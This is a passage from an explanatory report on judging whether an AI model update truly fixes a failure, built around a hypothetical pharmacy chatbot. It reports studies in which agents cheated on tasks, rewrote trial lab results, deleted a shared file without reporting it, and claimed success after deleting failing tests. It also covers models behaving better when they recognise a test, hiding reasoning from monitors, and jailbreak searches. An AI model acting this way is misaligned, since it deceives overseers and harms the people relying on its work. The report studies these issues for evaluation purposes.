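| Run both versions on the same cases | Put 1,000 questions to each version under the same conditions | Easier questions or different settings explain the improvement |
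| Test unrelated abilities | Ask about refills, opening hours and harmless medicines | The fix works by refusing too much, or has damaged something else |
| Have outsiders repeat the work | Ask pharmacists from elsewhere to write their own questions | The company picked tests it would pass |
| Watch real use | Review a sample of live conversations | The new version behaves well only in tests |

### Making the old version fail first

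Model A approved the ibuprofen in 60 of 100 re-runs, so a version that approves it in none of 100 has clearly changed. But if Model A also answers correctly when a tester leaves out the system prompt or the earlier part of the conversation, a correct answer from Model B in that set-up would not be evidence of a repair.

The tests also have to be run under the same conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that testers who compare models keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and standardise the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute improved results on hacking exercises by up to 59% just by giving models ten times the computing budget. A model given less time to work may also have less opportunity to misbehave, and a tester could mistake the difference for a repair.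 However, the playbook is mainly about measuring ability and leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour.

If the pharmacy has changed the model and the system prompt together, it should test all four combinations of old and new to separate their effects.

### Variants and fresh attacks

A held-out test checks the model on cases that the developer did not use to train or tune it. The developer must not have used close variants of those cases either. Without such a test, a fix that works only on the cases used to make it looks the same as one that works generally.

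In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried to stop 22 models from cheating on 23 cybersecurity tasks by changing only their instructions. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure, so a tester who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the fix.

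When a failure depends on an attacker, replaying the old attack is an even weaker test. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that drew harmful content from four generations of Google's Gemma models. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another, so Gemma 3 would have looked very safe against attacks designed for Gemma 2. When the researchers searched for new attacks, 33.7% succeeded against Gemma 3, compared with 19.0% against Gemma 2. They ran only three searches per model, so the ranking of the generations is tentative. Even so, testers need to search for new attacks on the new version, with as much effort as attackers put into the old one.

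### Failures that the update introduces

Suppose the pharmacy asks both versions the same 1,000 questions. The old one gets 60 wrong and the new one 30, so the pharmacy can truthfully announce that it has halved the errors. But 20 of those 30 errors are on questions the old version answered correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 20 | 940 |
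| Old version wrong | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 50 questions, left 10 wrong and broke 20. The overall improvement is real, because if the update had made no difference on balance, the 70 questions that changed would have split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Whether CareLine is safer depends on what the questions were about, so somebody has to read the 20 that broke. If those concerned doses for children and most of the 50 concerned delivery times, the new version is more dangerous even though it makes half as many errors.

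Researchers call these new failures "negative flips". *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) showed that they appear even when nobody has changed the design or the training data. Two copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starting weights, were each right on 78.3% of the test images but differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found new failures in language tasks too, even after the slightest changes in training.

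In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied updates to language models, such as the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They trained a small set of extra weights that pulled the new model towards the old one's predictions wherever the new one went wrong. This removed up to 40% of the new failures, so most remained even in the best case. They also argue that replacing one wrong answer with another can do harm, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. A pharmacist who knows that CareLine is unreliable about eye drops can check those answers, but would not know to check a new weak spot.

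Because a chatbot's answers vary, comparing a single answer from each version is a poor way to find new failures. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but while 11.0% of the questions got reliably better answers, 10.3% got reliably worse ones, and accuracy in physics fell overall. Some of this change is expected, since very high and very low scores tend to move towards the middle on a repeat test, but that doesn't explain why physics scores fell and law scores rose. A comparison based on one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli calculates that three answers per question would be enough for good reliability, so the extra work is modest.

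For now, developers have to run the cases to find out which ones an update breaks, though predicting them would take even less work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six pairs of models, such as low confidence in the new model's answer or a large shift from the old model's probabilities. The best sign varied with the task and the update. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked well if the researchers already knew which questions the old model had got right, but otherwise did little better than guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Of three updates they highlight, this clearly improved the results for only one, by 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. The old model fixed some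 new failures but got some questions wrong that the new model had answered correctly.

Misbehaviour can also return in a successor model. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave models 40 simulated jobs in which breaking a rule was the easy way to hit a target. In one, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but found only 30 who were eligible, and one model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. When the researchers compared nine models with their predecessors, five had a lower rate of misconduct and four had a higher one.

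An update can also make a model safer with one kind of input and less safe with another. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attacks on the newer GPT models succeeded 4% less often with text alone but 18% more often when they combined text with pictures. If CareLine accepts photographs of pill bottles, the pharmacy should also test it with photographs.

Newer models tend to be safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a strong link across 72 models between later release dates and fewer safety violations. The link was steady among Claude and GPT models but weaker or uneven among Gemini and Qwen models. This is a reason for mild optimism about Model B before anyone has tested it, but it is only weak evidence that a particular fault has been fixed.

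Tests of unrelated abilities can also make a good repair look harmful. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If a developer stopped such a model from cheating, its pass rate could fall by more than a third with no loss of skill. Testers should check how the old version got its score before they treat a lower one as a sign of damage.

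### How many trials are enough

The retrained CareLine passes 300 held-out trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The pharmacy can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper limit at the same confidence level. By that rule, 100 clean trials rule out rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. With 50 questions a day about dangerous combinations, a 1% failure rate would mean one bad answer every two days on average.

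The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the questions customers ask. Three hundred repeats of one question are evidence about that question only. Li and colleagues saw no misbehavior from Claude Opus 4.7 in 80 runs, but these were two versions of each of 40 scenarios, so they correctly based the calculation on 40. The model's true failure rate on such scenarios could still have been as high as 8.81%, by a slightly stricter formula than the one above.

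Showing that a rare fault has become rarer takes far more trials. Suppose the old version fails 2% of the time and the pharmacy hopes the new one fails 1% of the time. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, known as 80% power, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. For those standards, the number of trials needed for each version is about

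7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. With 0.02 and 0.01, the answer is about 2,300. The old version would then fail about 46 times and the new one about 23. With 300 trials each, the expected counts would be 6 and 3, and the pharmacy would detect a genuine halving less than one time in five.

Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. About 800 are enough if the old version also failed every case that the new version fails. If the two versions fail on unrelated cases, sharing cases reduces the number by almost nothing, and the research on new failures suggests that developers shouldn't expect much overlap.

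A drop from 60 failures in 100 to none would be obvious after a few dozen trials. Confirming a fix for a rare fault takes thousands of trials, yet rare faults are also the easiest for a company to declare fixed after a handful of good answers.

### When developers train towards the test

Once a failure is public, everyone knows what an incident-specific test (one built to resemble the failure) will look like, and the obvious repair is to train the model on similar cases. A good score is weaker evidence of a real fix the more closely the training resembles the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked the same as going for the coin, and nobody could have told the difference without moving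 the coin.

If the pharmacy drew its 500 corrected answers and its 300 test questions from the same list, a perfect score might mean only that CareLine had learned the list. OpenAI's playbook treats close variants of test questions in the training data as contamination, and recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. But if developers adjust the training after each bad score and test again, they will eventually find a version that suits the test, even if the questions stay private and never enter the training data. This is why it mattered whether OpenAI had finished training GPT-6 Astra before it built the tests on which Astra scored zero.

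A new version may pass the original test only because the failure was publicized and used in training, so a pass is no longer good evidence that the fix works. But if the new version still approves ibuprofen for the customer on warfarin, the fix has failed. The pharmacy should therefore keep the original conversation in its release tests permanently, and write new questions whenever it wants to claim success.

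### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, as people do when they know an inspector is present, because much of its training consisted of graded exercises.

Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if told that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But according to OpenAI's playbook, Apollo found at least moderate signs in 52% of these samples that the model suspected an alignment test, based on its written reasoning, compared with none of the comparison samples. The good behaviour may have been sincere, or the model may have worked out which behaviour the testers wanted to see.

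Evaluation awareness is especially likely to mislead when the old and new versions differ in it. Suppose Model A fails 2% of the time whether or not it is being tested. Model B also fails 2% of the time with real customers, but it recognises half of all tests and never fails those. In 2,300 trials each, Model A would fail about 46 times and Model B about 23. This would meet the usual statistical standard for showing that the failure rate had halved, but the pharmacy's customers would see the same failure rate as before. Running more trials would only make the pharmacy more confident that the new model was better.

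Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work. The pharmacy could take real refill conversations, remove the names, and insert the dangerous question where a customer might ask it. It could also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If failures occur only in the runs without a mention, the good overall score is suspect. This check is incomplete because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

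### What outside testers can settle

Outsiders can catch a company that chose convenient tests, but only if they examine the repair. After the Hugging Face incident, Greenblatt and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI twice invited them back to clarify questions and supply more data. Their investigation of what the agents had done was unusually thorough for an outside one, but it did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation, so it is not evidence that the remedy worked.

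A different kind of outside test became available on 1 December 2026, when the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests on many developers' models. Gray Swan runs new releases on the tracker's 17 benchmarks and publishes the results, but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Among 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's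 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A gap that wide can't be due to sampling chance. The tracker can also show whether a successor behaves better than its predecessor on tasks its developer didn't choose. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. That is good evidence of an improvement, though Opus 5's figure has a margin of error too. Smaller gaps mean little with only 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and the 0.3-point difference between Astra and Sol is not a good reason to prefer Astra.

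The tracker is much less useful for judging a particular repair. It may not include the case that failed, and a better score doesn't show which change produced it. A low cheating rate in one area also may not carry over to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on tests of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, although they had cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it. Those tests used earlier models, so they don't contradict Gray Swan's figures, but models may well cheat more on harder tasks where they have more to gain from it.

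Gray Swan pays for the public tests and keeps editorial control, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors"). It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the rankings will start a "race to the top". If they do, developers will have a strong reason to train against this kind of cheating in particular, and scores may improve faster than behaviour elsewhere, which private test items can slow but not prevent.

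### Watching real use

Monitoring real conversations is the best check on evaluation awareness, because the model is not being tested in them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In around 2% the agent severely misrepresented its success, and in around 2% it evaded oversight, for example by merging code into the main project without permission. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work.

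To find out whether an update had halved either rate, a developer would need about 2,300 sessions with each version. A popular coding agent could supply those quickly. CareLine gets only 50 questions a day about dangerous combinations, so testing each version would take 46 days, and pharmacists would have to read 4,600 answers in all.

Comparisons over time have another weakness, because the customers change too. After the warfarin story, some people on blood thinners will stop asking CareLine about painkillers, and others will ask just to see what it says. To compare the versions on the same questions, the pharmacy can run the old one in the background on live questions, without showing anyone its answers, and have pharmacists judge both sets of answers without knowing which version wrote which. The usual remedy is to give each version to a random half of the customers, but that would be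 wrong here because the pharmacy knows the old version is dangerous.

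## What the old model's record proves about the new one

When the pharmacy replaces Model A, it already has a large file on the model: test questions and scores, complaints, tricks that got past the filters, and counts from months of ordinary use. Much of this describes how Model A's weights behaved, and Model B has different weights. The pharmacy has to decide which parts of the file it can still use and which work it must redo.

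### What carries over

Test questions stay useful whichever model answers them, but the answers are evidence mainly about the model that gave them.

| Evidence about Model A | Use once Model B is running |
|---|---|
| Test questions and marking rules | Carry over |
| Known attacks | Carry over as tests, though Model B may resist them and fall for new ones |
| Incident reports and past conversations | Carry over, because they show what customers ask and what can go wrong |
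| Lessons about process, such as the missing release test for drug interactions | Carry over while the same company builds and tests the model |
| Test scores | The pharmacy must run the tests again |
| Red-team results, from testers who attack the system on purpose | The testers must attack again |
| Failure rate from long use | Largely lost, because only long use of Model B can replace it |

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a law firm that tests an AI drafting assistant on the firm's own requests. Even a good result doesn't show how a later build will perform, because the test sampled neither that build nor the period after the update. The firm can freeze the components it tested, or approve the assistant on the condition that the firm retests it after each update.

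Replaying past conversations can partly make up for the lost failure rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replayed old conversations with new GPT-5 models, as it later did to compare Sol with Astra, and used the replies to forecast how often each new model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds and was no more accurate overall.

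The old model's failure rates are somewhat useful for predicting the new model's. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation predicted eight of those 11 better than the old rates did. The old rates worked best where little had changed, and a developer can't be sure in advance which rates will stay about the same.

A successor can also develop a fault that its predecessor never had. GPT-5.1 began using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation would have revealed this before release. It later forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. Rare disasters are harder to forecast, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations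 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Why old and new system cards rarely match

Model B's published scores are probably not directly comparable with the ones Model A got at its own launch. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards that do not reappear in the new tables are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Where an older model does reappear, its figures may come from a later version than the one OpenAI tested at launch.

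These changes can easily distort a comparison. OpenAI went from tracking six categories of misaligned behaviour to 11, so a newer model could be flagged more often without behaving any worse. It also corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. The sound method is to run both models on the same current tests, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is possible only if the old model is still available.

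OpenAI also dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement. But the tests can still reveal deterioration, and if a developer stops publishing the results, outsiders can't check whether a later model has kept its predecessor's strength. This is another reason to keep the warfarin question in CareLine's release tests.

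The card contains good examples of reuse as well. OpenAI checked whether Astra repeated factual errors that users had reported in past conversations. It also reused jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some of these comparisons favour the successor because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. OpenAI partly corrected for this by adding attackers that adapt to Astra's answers.

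### How long a clean record takes to rebuild

Suppose CareLine has handled 1,000,000 sessions on Model A, and the pharmacy knows of one serious failure, the warfarin case. The observed rate is one per million, but the pharmacy could have been lucky and the true rate could be higher. As with its test trials, the pharmacy can allow for luck by calculating an upper bound that it can be 95% confident the true rate is below. For one failure, this bound is 4.74 divided by the number of sessions, or 4.74 per million.

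Model B then completes 10,000 sessions with no serious failure. Dividing 3, or more exactly 2.996, by the number of sessions, as in the earlier rule for clean records, gives an upper limit of 300 serious failures per million sessions. That limit is 63 times as high as Model A's, despite Model B's clean record. Model B would need 2.996 ÷ 0.00000474, or about 632,000, clean sessions to match Model A's limit.

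| Record | Sessions | Serious failures | 95% upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000,000 | 1 | 4.74 |
| Model B after one day | 10,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Model B after nine weeks | 632,000 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Model B with one failure | 1,000,000 | 1 | 4.74 |

The times are based on the assumption that each of CareLine's 10,000 daily questions is one session. If the pharmacy changed models every eight to 11 weeks, as OpenAI has recently done, each new model would be almost due for replacement by the time its record matched Model A's.

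One failure would raise the requirement from 632,000 sessions to a million, and a second would raise it to about 1.33 million. Salako and Zhao (2022) also find, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, that each extra failure requires much more testing.

Like the calculation for test trials, this one assumes that sessions are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. In the paper's most extreme case, the first outcome determines all the others, so a million clean runs provide no more evidence than one. CareLine would be far from that extreme, but 10,000 sessions from a quiet day could be mostly refills, with few chances for a dangerous answer.

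Model A's figure counts only the failures that came to light. Model A approved the ibuprofen so often in re-runs that it probably gave many more bad answers over a million sessions. The pharmacy will look harder for failures after the scandal, so Model B could appear worse than Model A even if it is safer.

### Borrowing the old model's record

The pharmacy may want a shortcut to avoid waiting nine weeks. Because it believes Model B is better than Model A, it could treat Model A's record as a cautious estimate for Model B and improve that estimate with a short test. Engineers often use this kind of argument. For example, the US has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to ones already on sale.

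*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines the use of an old system's record to assess its replacement in safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. It uses Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a prior distribution (a list of possible failure rates and how likely each one is) and updates it with test results. The paper found that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one can give results that are too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse.

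An invented example shows how this happens. The old system fails either once in 1,000 runs or once in 100,000, and the assessor thinks the two rates are equally likely. The successor fails once in 5,000 runs in the first case and once in 100,000 in the second, so it can't be worse than the old system. The table gives the expected failure rate after different numbers of runs without a failure.

| Clean runs | Expected failures per million, with the old system's prior | Expected failures per million, with the correct prior |
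|---|---|---|
| 0 | 505 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 278 | 96 |
| 2,500 | 87 | 83 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 35 |

After 5,000 clean runs, the borrowed prior is too optimistic by a factor of almost four. It looks safe to use because it is much too pessimistic before testing.

A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 runs without a failure, so the clean test all but rules it out. But the successor's bad case is one failure in 5,000 runs, and a system with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing the same test. The clean result therefore lowers the probability of the bad case only from 50% to 28%. The improvement made the bad case milder but also much harder to detect, so using a prior borrowed from the old model means treating the test as having ruled out a fault that it could easily have missed.

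To avoid this error, Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, and then calculates the worst result across all priors that fit those beliefs. In one of their examples, the old system is expected to fail about once in 1,000 runs. If the assessor is certain the new system is no worse, and it completes 100,000 runs without failure, the worst-case expected rate is 26 failures per million runs, compared with about 9 per million under the borrowed prior.

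The result depends heavily on confidence in the improvement. With 90% confidence instead of certainty, the same 100,000 runs support a failure rate no better than 114 per million. An ordinary calculation that ignores the old system supports that rate with 99% confidence after 40,394 clean runs. The comparison is rough because one figure is an expected rate and the other is a bound, but under this method a moderately confident assessor gains nothing from the old record.

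The pharmacy would struggle to justify even 90% confidence if its only reason were that Model B is newer. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, and only five had a lower rate of misconduct. Tests of Model B itself could raise the pharmacy's confidence, but counting those tests again as the clean runs would use the same evidence twice.

Littlewood and colleagues accept that their estimates will sometimes be too pessimistic to use directly, and recommend them as a check on more optimistic methods. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the cautious choice of prior also depends on the claim. A prior that is cautious about the chance of completing the next 1,000 sessions without a failure may not be cautious about the failure rate.

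### How small a change must be

If the pharmacy patches Model A instead of replacing it, more of the model's record may still count as evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, accepts a history of good service only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this may be too strict. They argue that small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to calculate how much weaker it is as evidence.

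For a language model, the kind of change matters more than its size.

| Change to CareLine | What still stands |
|---|---|
| New colours in the chat window | The whole record, if the model receives identical inputs |
| A filter that can only pass a question to a pharmacist | The upper bound on harmful answers, but not the record of helpfulness |
| Rollback to the January weights | The January record, if the prompt and the way people use CareLine are also unchanged |
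| A new line in the system prompt | Test questions and known attacks, with scores to check again |
| Retraining on 500 corrected answers | The same as for a new line in the prompt |

The filter is the most useful case. Every harmful answer that gets through it is one that CareLine would have given without it, so the filter can't raise the rate of harmful answers. Salako and colleagues make this argument for adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, but allow for a small chance of unforeseen side effects. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) similarly requires no new evidence for a change to an AI system that makes statistical decisions if the change can only replace a rejection with a deferral. The argument fails if the filter sends questions to another model, as Anthropic's did with Fable 5, because that model can make its own mistakes.

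A rollback restores the same weights, but the conditions in which the model is used may have changed. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused a guidance component from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would not subject it to harsher conditions. CareLine's conditions have changed too if hundreds of people are now trying to make it approve dangerous combinations.

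Retraining is the hardest case, because a small, harmless-looking change can affect safety. *SafeTune* (2026) cites research in which training on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Cautious training settings do not reliably prevent this. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), the most affected model still changed significantly under such settings.

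*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether the size of a change to a model predicts its effect. With only a quarter of a fine-tuning update applied, a model's measured safety in Korean got worse by 4.0 percentage points, with no detectable loss of skill at its task. The full update made it 14.1 points worse, while random changes to the weights of the same size as the full update had no detectable effect. A developer therefore can't assume the old model's safety record still applies just because the weights barely changed or because the new model does its job as well as before.

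Changing a setting can alter a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share of the training data grew, but with reasoning on, it behaved no differently from a model trained on correct advice until that share reached 90%. If the pharmacy tested Model A with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money, the test results might not apply to the chatbot its customers were using. Kaplan damaged the model deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often such differences occur in practice.

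A developer that wants to keep relying on a model's old record after a patch can test for changes, but finding none is not enough, because the test may have missed one. Kaplan first compares a model with itself to measure how much results vary by chance, then reports how large a change the test could have missed. If the pharmacy's comparison could miss a rise of three percentage points in the failure rate, it can't support a claim about failures per million.

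The pharmacy should decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case name the model version it covers and the events, such as a model update, that require a reassessment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the evidence should carry dates and links to earlier versions. CareLine's file would then show which scores came from the January weights and which came from the March weights.

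### When the old record is a bad one

A poor record is a weak basis for claims about a successor. This partly supports the view that the pharmacy would lose nothing useful by losing the record of Model A, which put a customer in hospital. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that an old system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. By Littlewood and colleagues' method, the new system's worst-case expected failure rate after 10,000 runs without a failure is still one in 1,000, and further clean runs can't lower it. An assessor who ignored the old system would get a 95% upper bound of 0.3 in 1,000 from the same test.

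The pharmacy loses nothing by setting aside Model A's results as support for Model B on the warfarin question. Model A got that question wrong more than half the time, so knowing that Model B is no worse would give the pharmacy almost no assurance.

People can lose trust in a model over one fault even when the rest of its record is good. If Model A handled refills and delivery questions well for a million sessions, the pharmacy gives up useful evidence by switching to Model B, which could fail at something Model A did reliably. Switching may still be right, but the pharmacy should take the weeks of extra monitoring into account when it decides.

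The record of the failure is also worth keeping, because the warfarin conversation, the testers' variants and the 100 re-runs show where to test Model B first, especially if the two models share training data or graders.

If the two models are similar enough that Model A's good results are evidence about Model B, so are its bad ones. The pharmacy can still reasonably treat old failures as reasons to test Model B without treating old successes as proof that it is safe, because an unnecessary test takes a few hours, while false reassurance could put another customer in hospital.

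## Promises, legal duties and the retirement of the old model

Most of Model A's test results are no longer useful once Model B replaces it. The pharmacy's promises about CareLine may still apply, depending on what they cover.

Suppose the pharmacy had told customers that its pharmacists had checked Model A's answers about common medicines. That statement is about a named model, and it no longer applies when Model B replaces it, because nobody has checked Model B. If the pharmacy had also promised to publish test results for every "advanced medical model" it used, that promise would cover Model B only if Model B met the pharmacy's own definition of the term. A promise to always refer questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist is about the company's conduct. It applies whichever model is running and whatever the chatbot is called, though the pharmacy can still break or withdraw it.

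### A class that left out the successor

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson pointed to a 2023 statement, which gave priority in safety testing only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". By that definition, OpenAI may well have kept its promise.

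Many businesses were likely to use GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4o, since OpenAI had marketed it by comparing the two. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran it on both models. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old system prompt did not help, and sometimes raised the error rate. SplxAI got better results by writing a prompt from scratch, which took four to five hours.

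SplxAI tested only one kind of chatbot and has a commercial interest in finding faults, so its "three times" figure is not a general measure of GPT-4.1's safety. The result does show a weakness in how OpenAI defined the class, because a model can be less powerful than frontier models and still do its predecessor's job worse.

There is a reasonable case for requiring full safety reports for only a narrow class of models, because the reports take time and a company that had to write one for every small update might release fewer fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he objected that OpenAI should have been clearer that it had backed off. For a replacement after a failure, a better class would be any model that takes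 over the work of one already in service. That would have covered GPT-4.1 wherever OpenAI offered it as an upgrade, and would cover Model B.

### A promise without a number

GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so OpenAI promised in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Replacing Astra would not end this promise, because OpenAI made it about future models. But the card doesn't state the limit, and OpenAI would decide whether a new way of showing good behaviour was good enough.

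OpenAI could have tied a promise to one of its own measurements. One test measures whether a model can follow an odd instruction about its own reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. A model that can do this may also be able to hide its thinking from a monitor. On reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. If OpenAI had promised to withhold any model that scored above 75%, outsiders could check the next system card to see whether it had kept its promise. Because OpenAI has not stated a limit, a successor could score 90% and the company could say that the limit was higher.

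OpenAI was still investigating why the score had risen, and a limit set too early might have relied on a poor measure. The company said it planned to share more about its approach in the coming months. Until it announces a limit, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept the promise.

### What the EU requires after a change

Legal duties mostly attach to companies and their products, so a new model does not cancel them. It may also trigger new checks.

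The EU's AI Act is strictest about "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and education and some built into regulated products such as medical devices. Software sold for checking drug interactions could be high-risk, though a chatbot for refills probably isn't. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market under its own name, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

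The 2024 wording of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change to a system already on the market is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, changed parts of Article 43 but not this definition.

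Replacing Model A with Model B would almost certainly qualify, unless the pharmacy had planned the change in its first assessment. A patch is harder to classify. An emergency sentence in the system prompt was not planned, but it should make the answers safer, and it is unclear from the definition whether an improvement "affects" compliance. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, suggests that a change makes the system a new one if it "may affect" compliance, which is a wider test. Courts can use recitals to interpret the articles, but not to override them. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, if the provider set out the changes in advance. That exception would not cover a patch that engineers wrote in response to an unexpected problem.

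A new assessment also doesn't always have to involve anyone outside the company. For most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and education, the provider does the assessment itself. Many medical devices need an assessment by an outside body.

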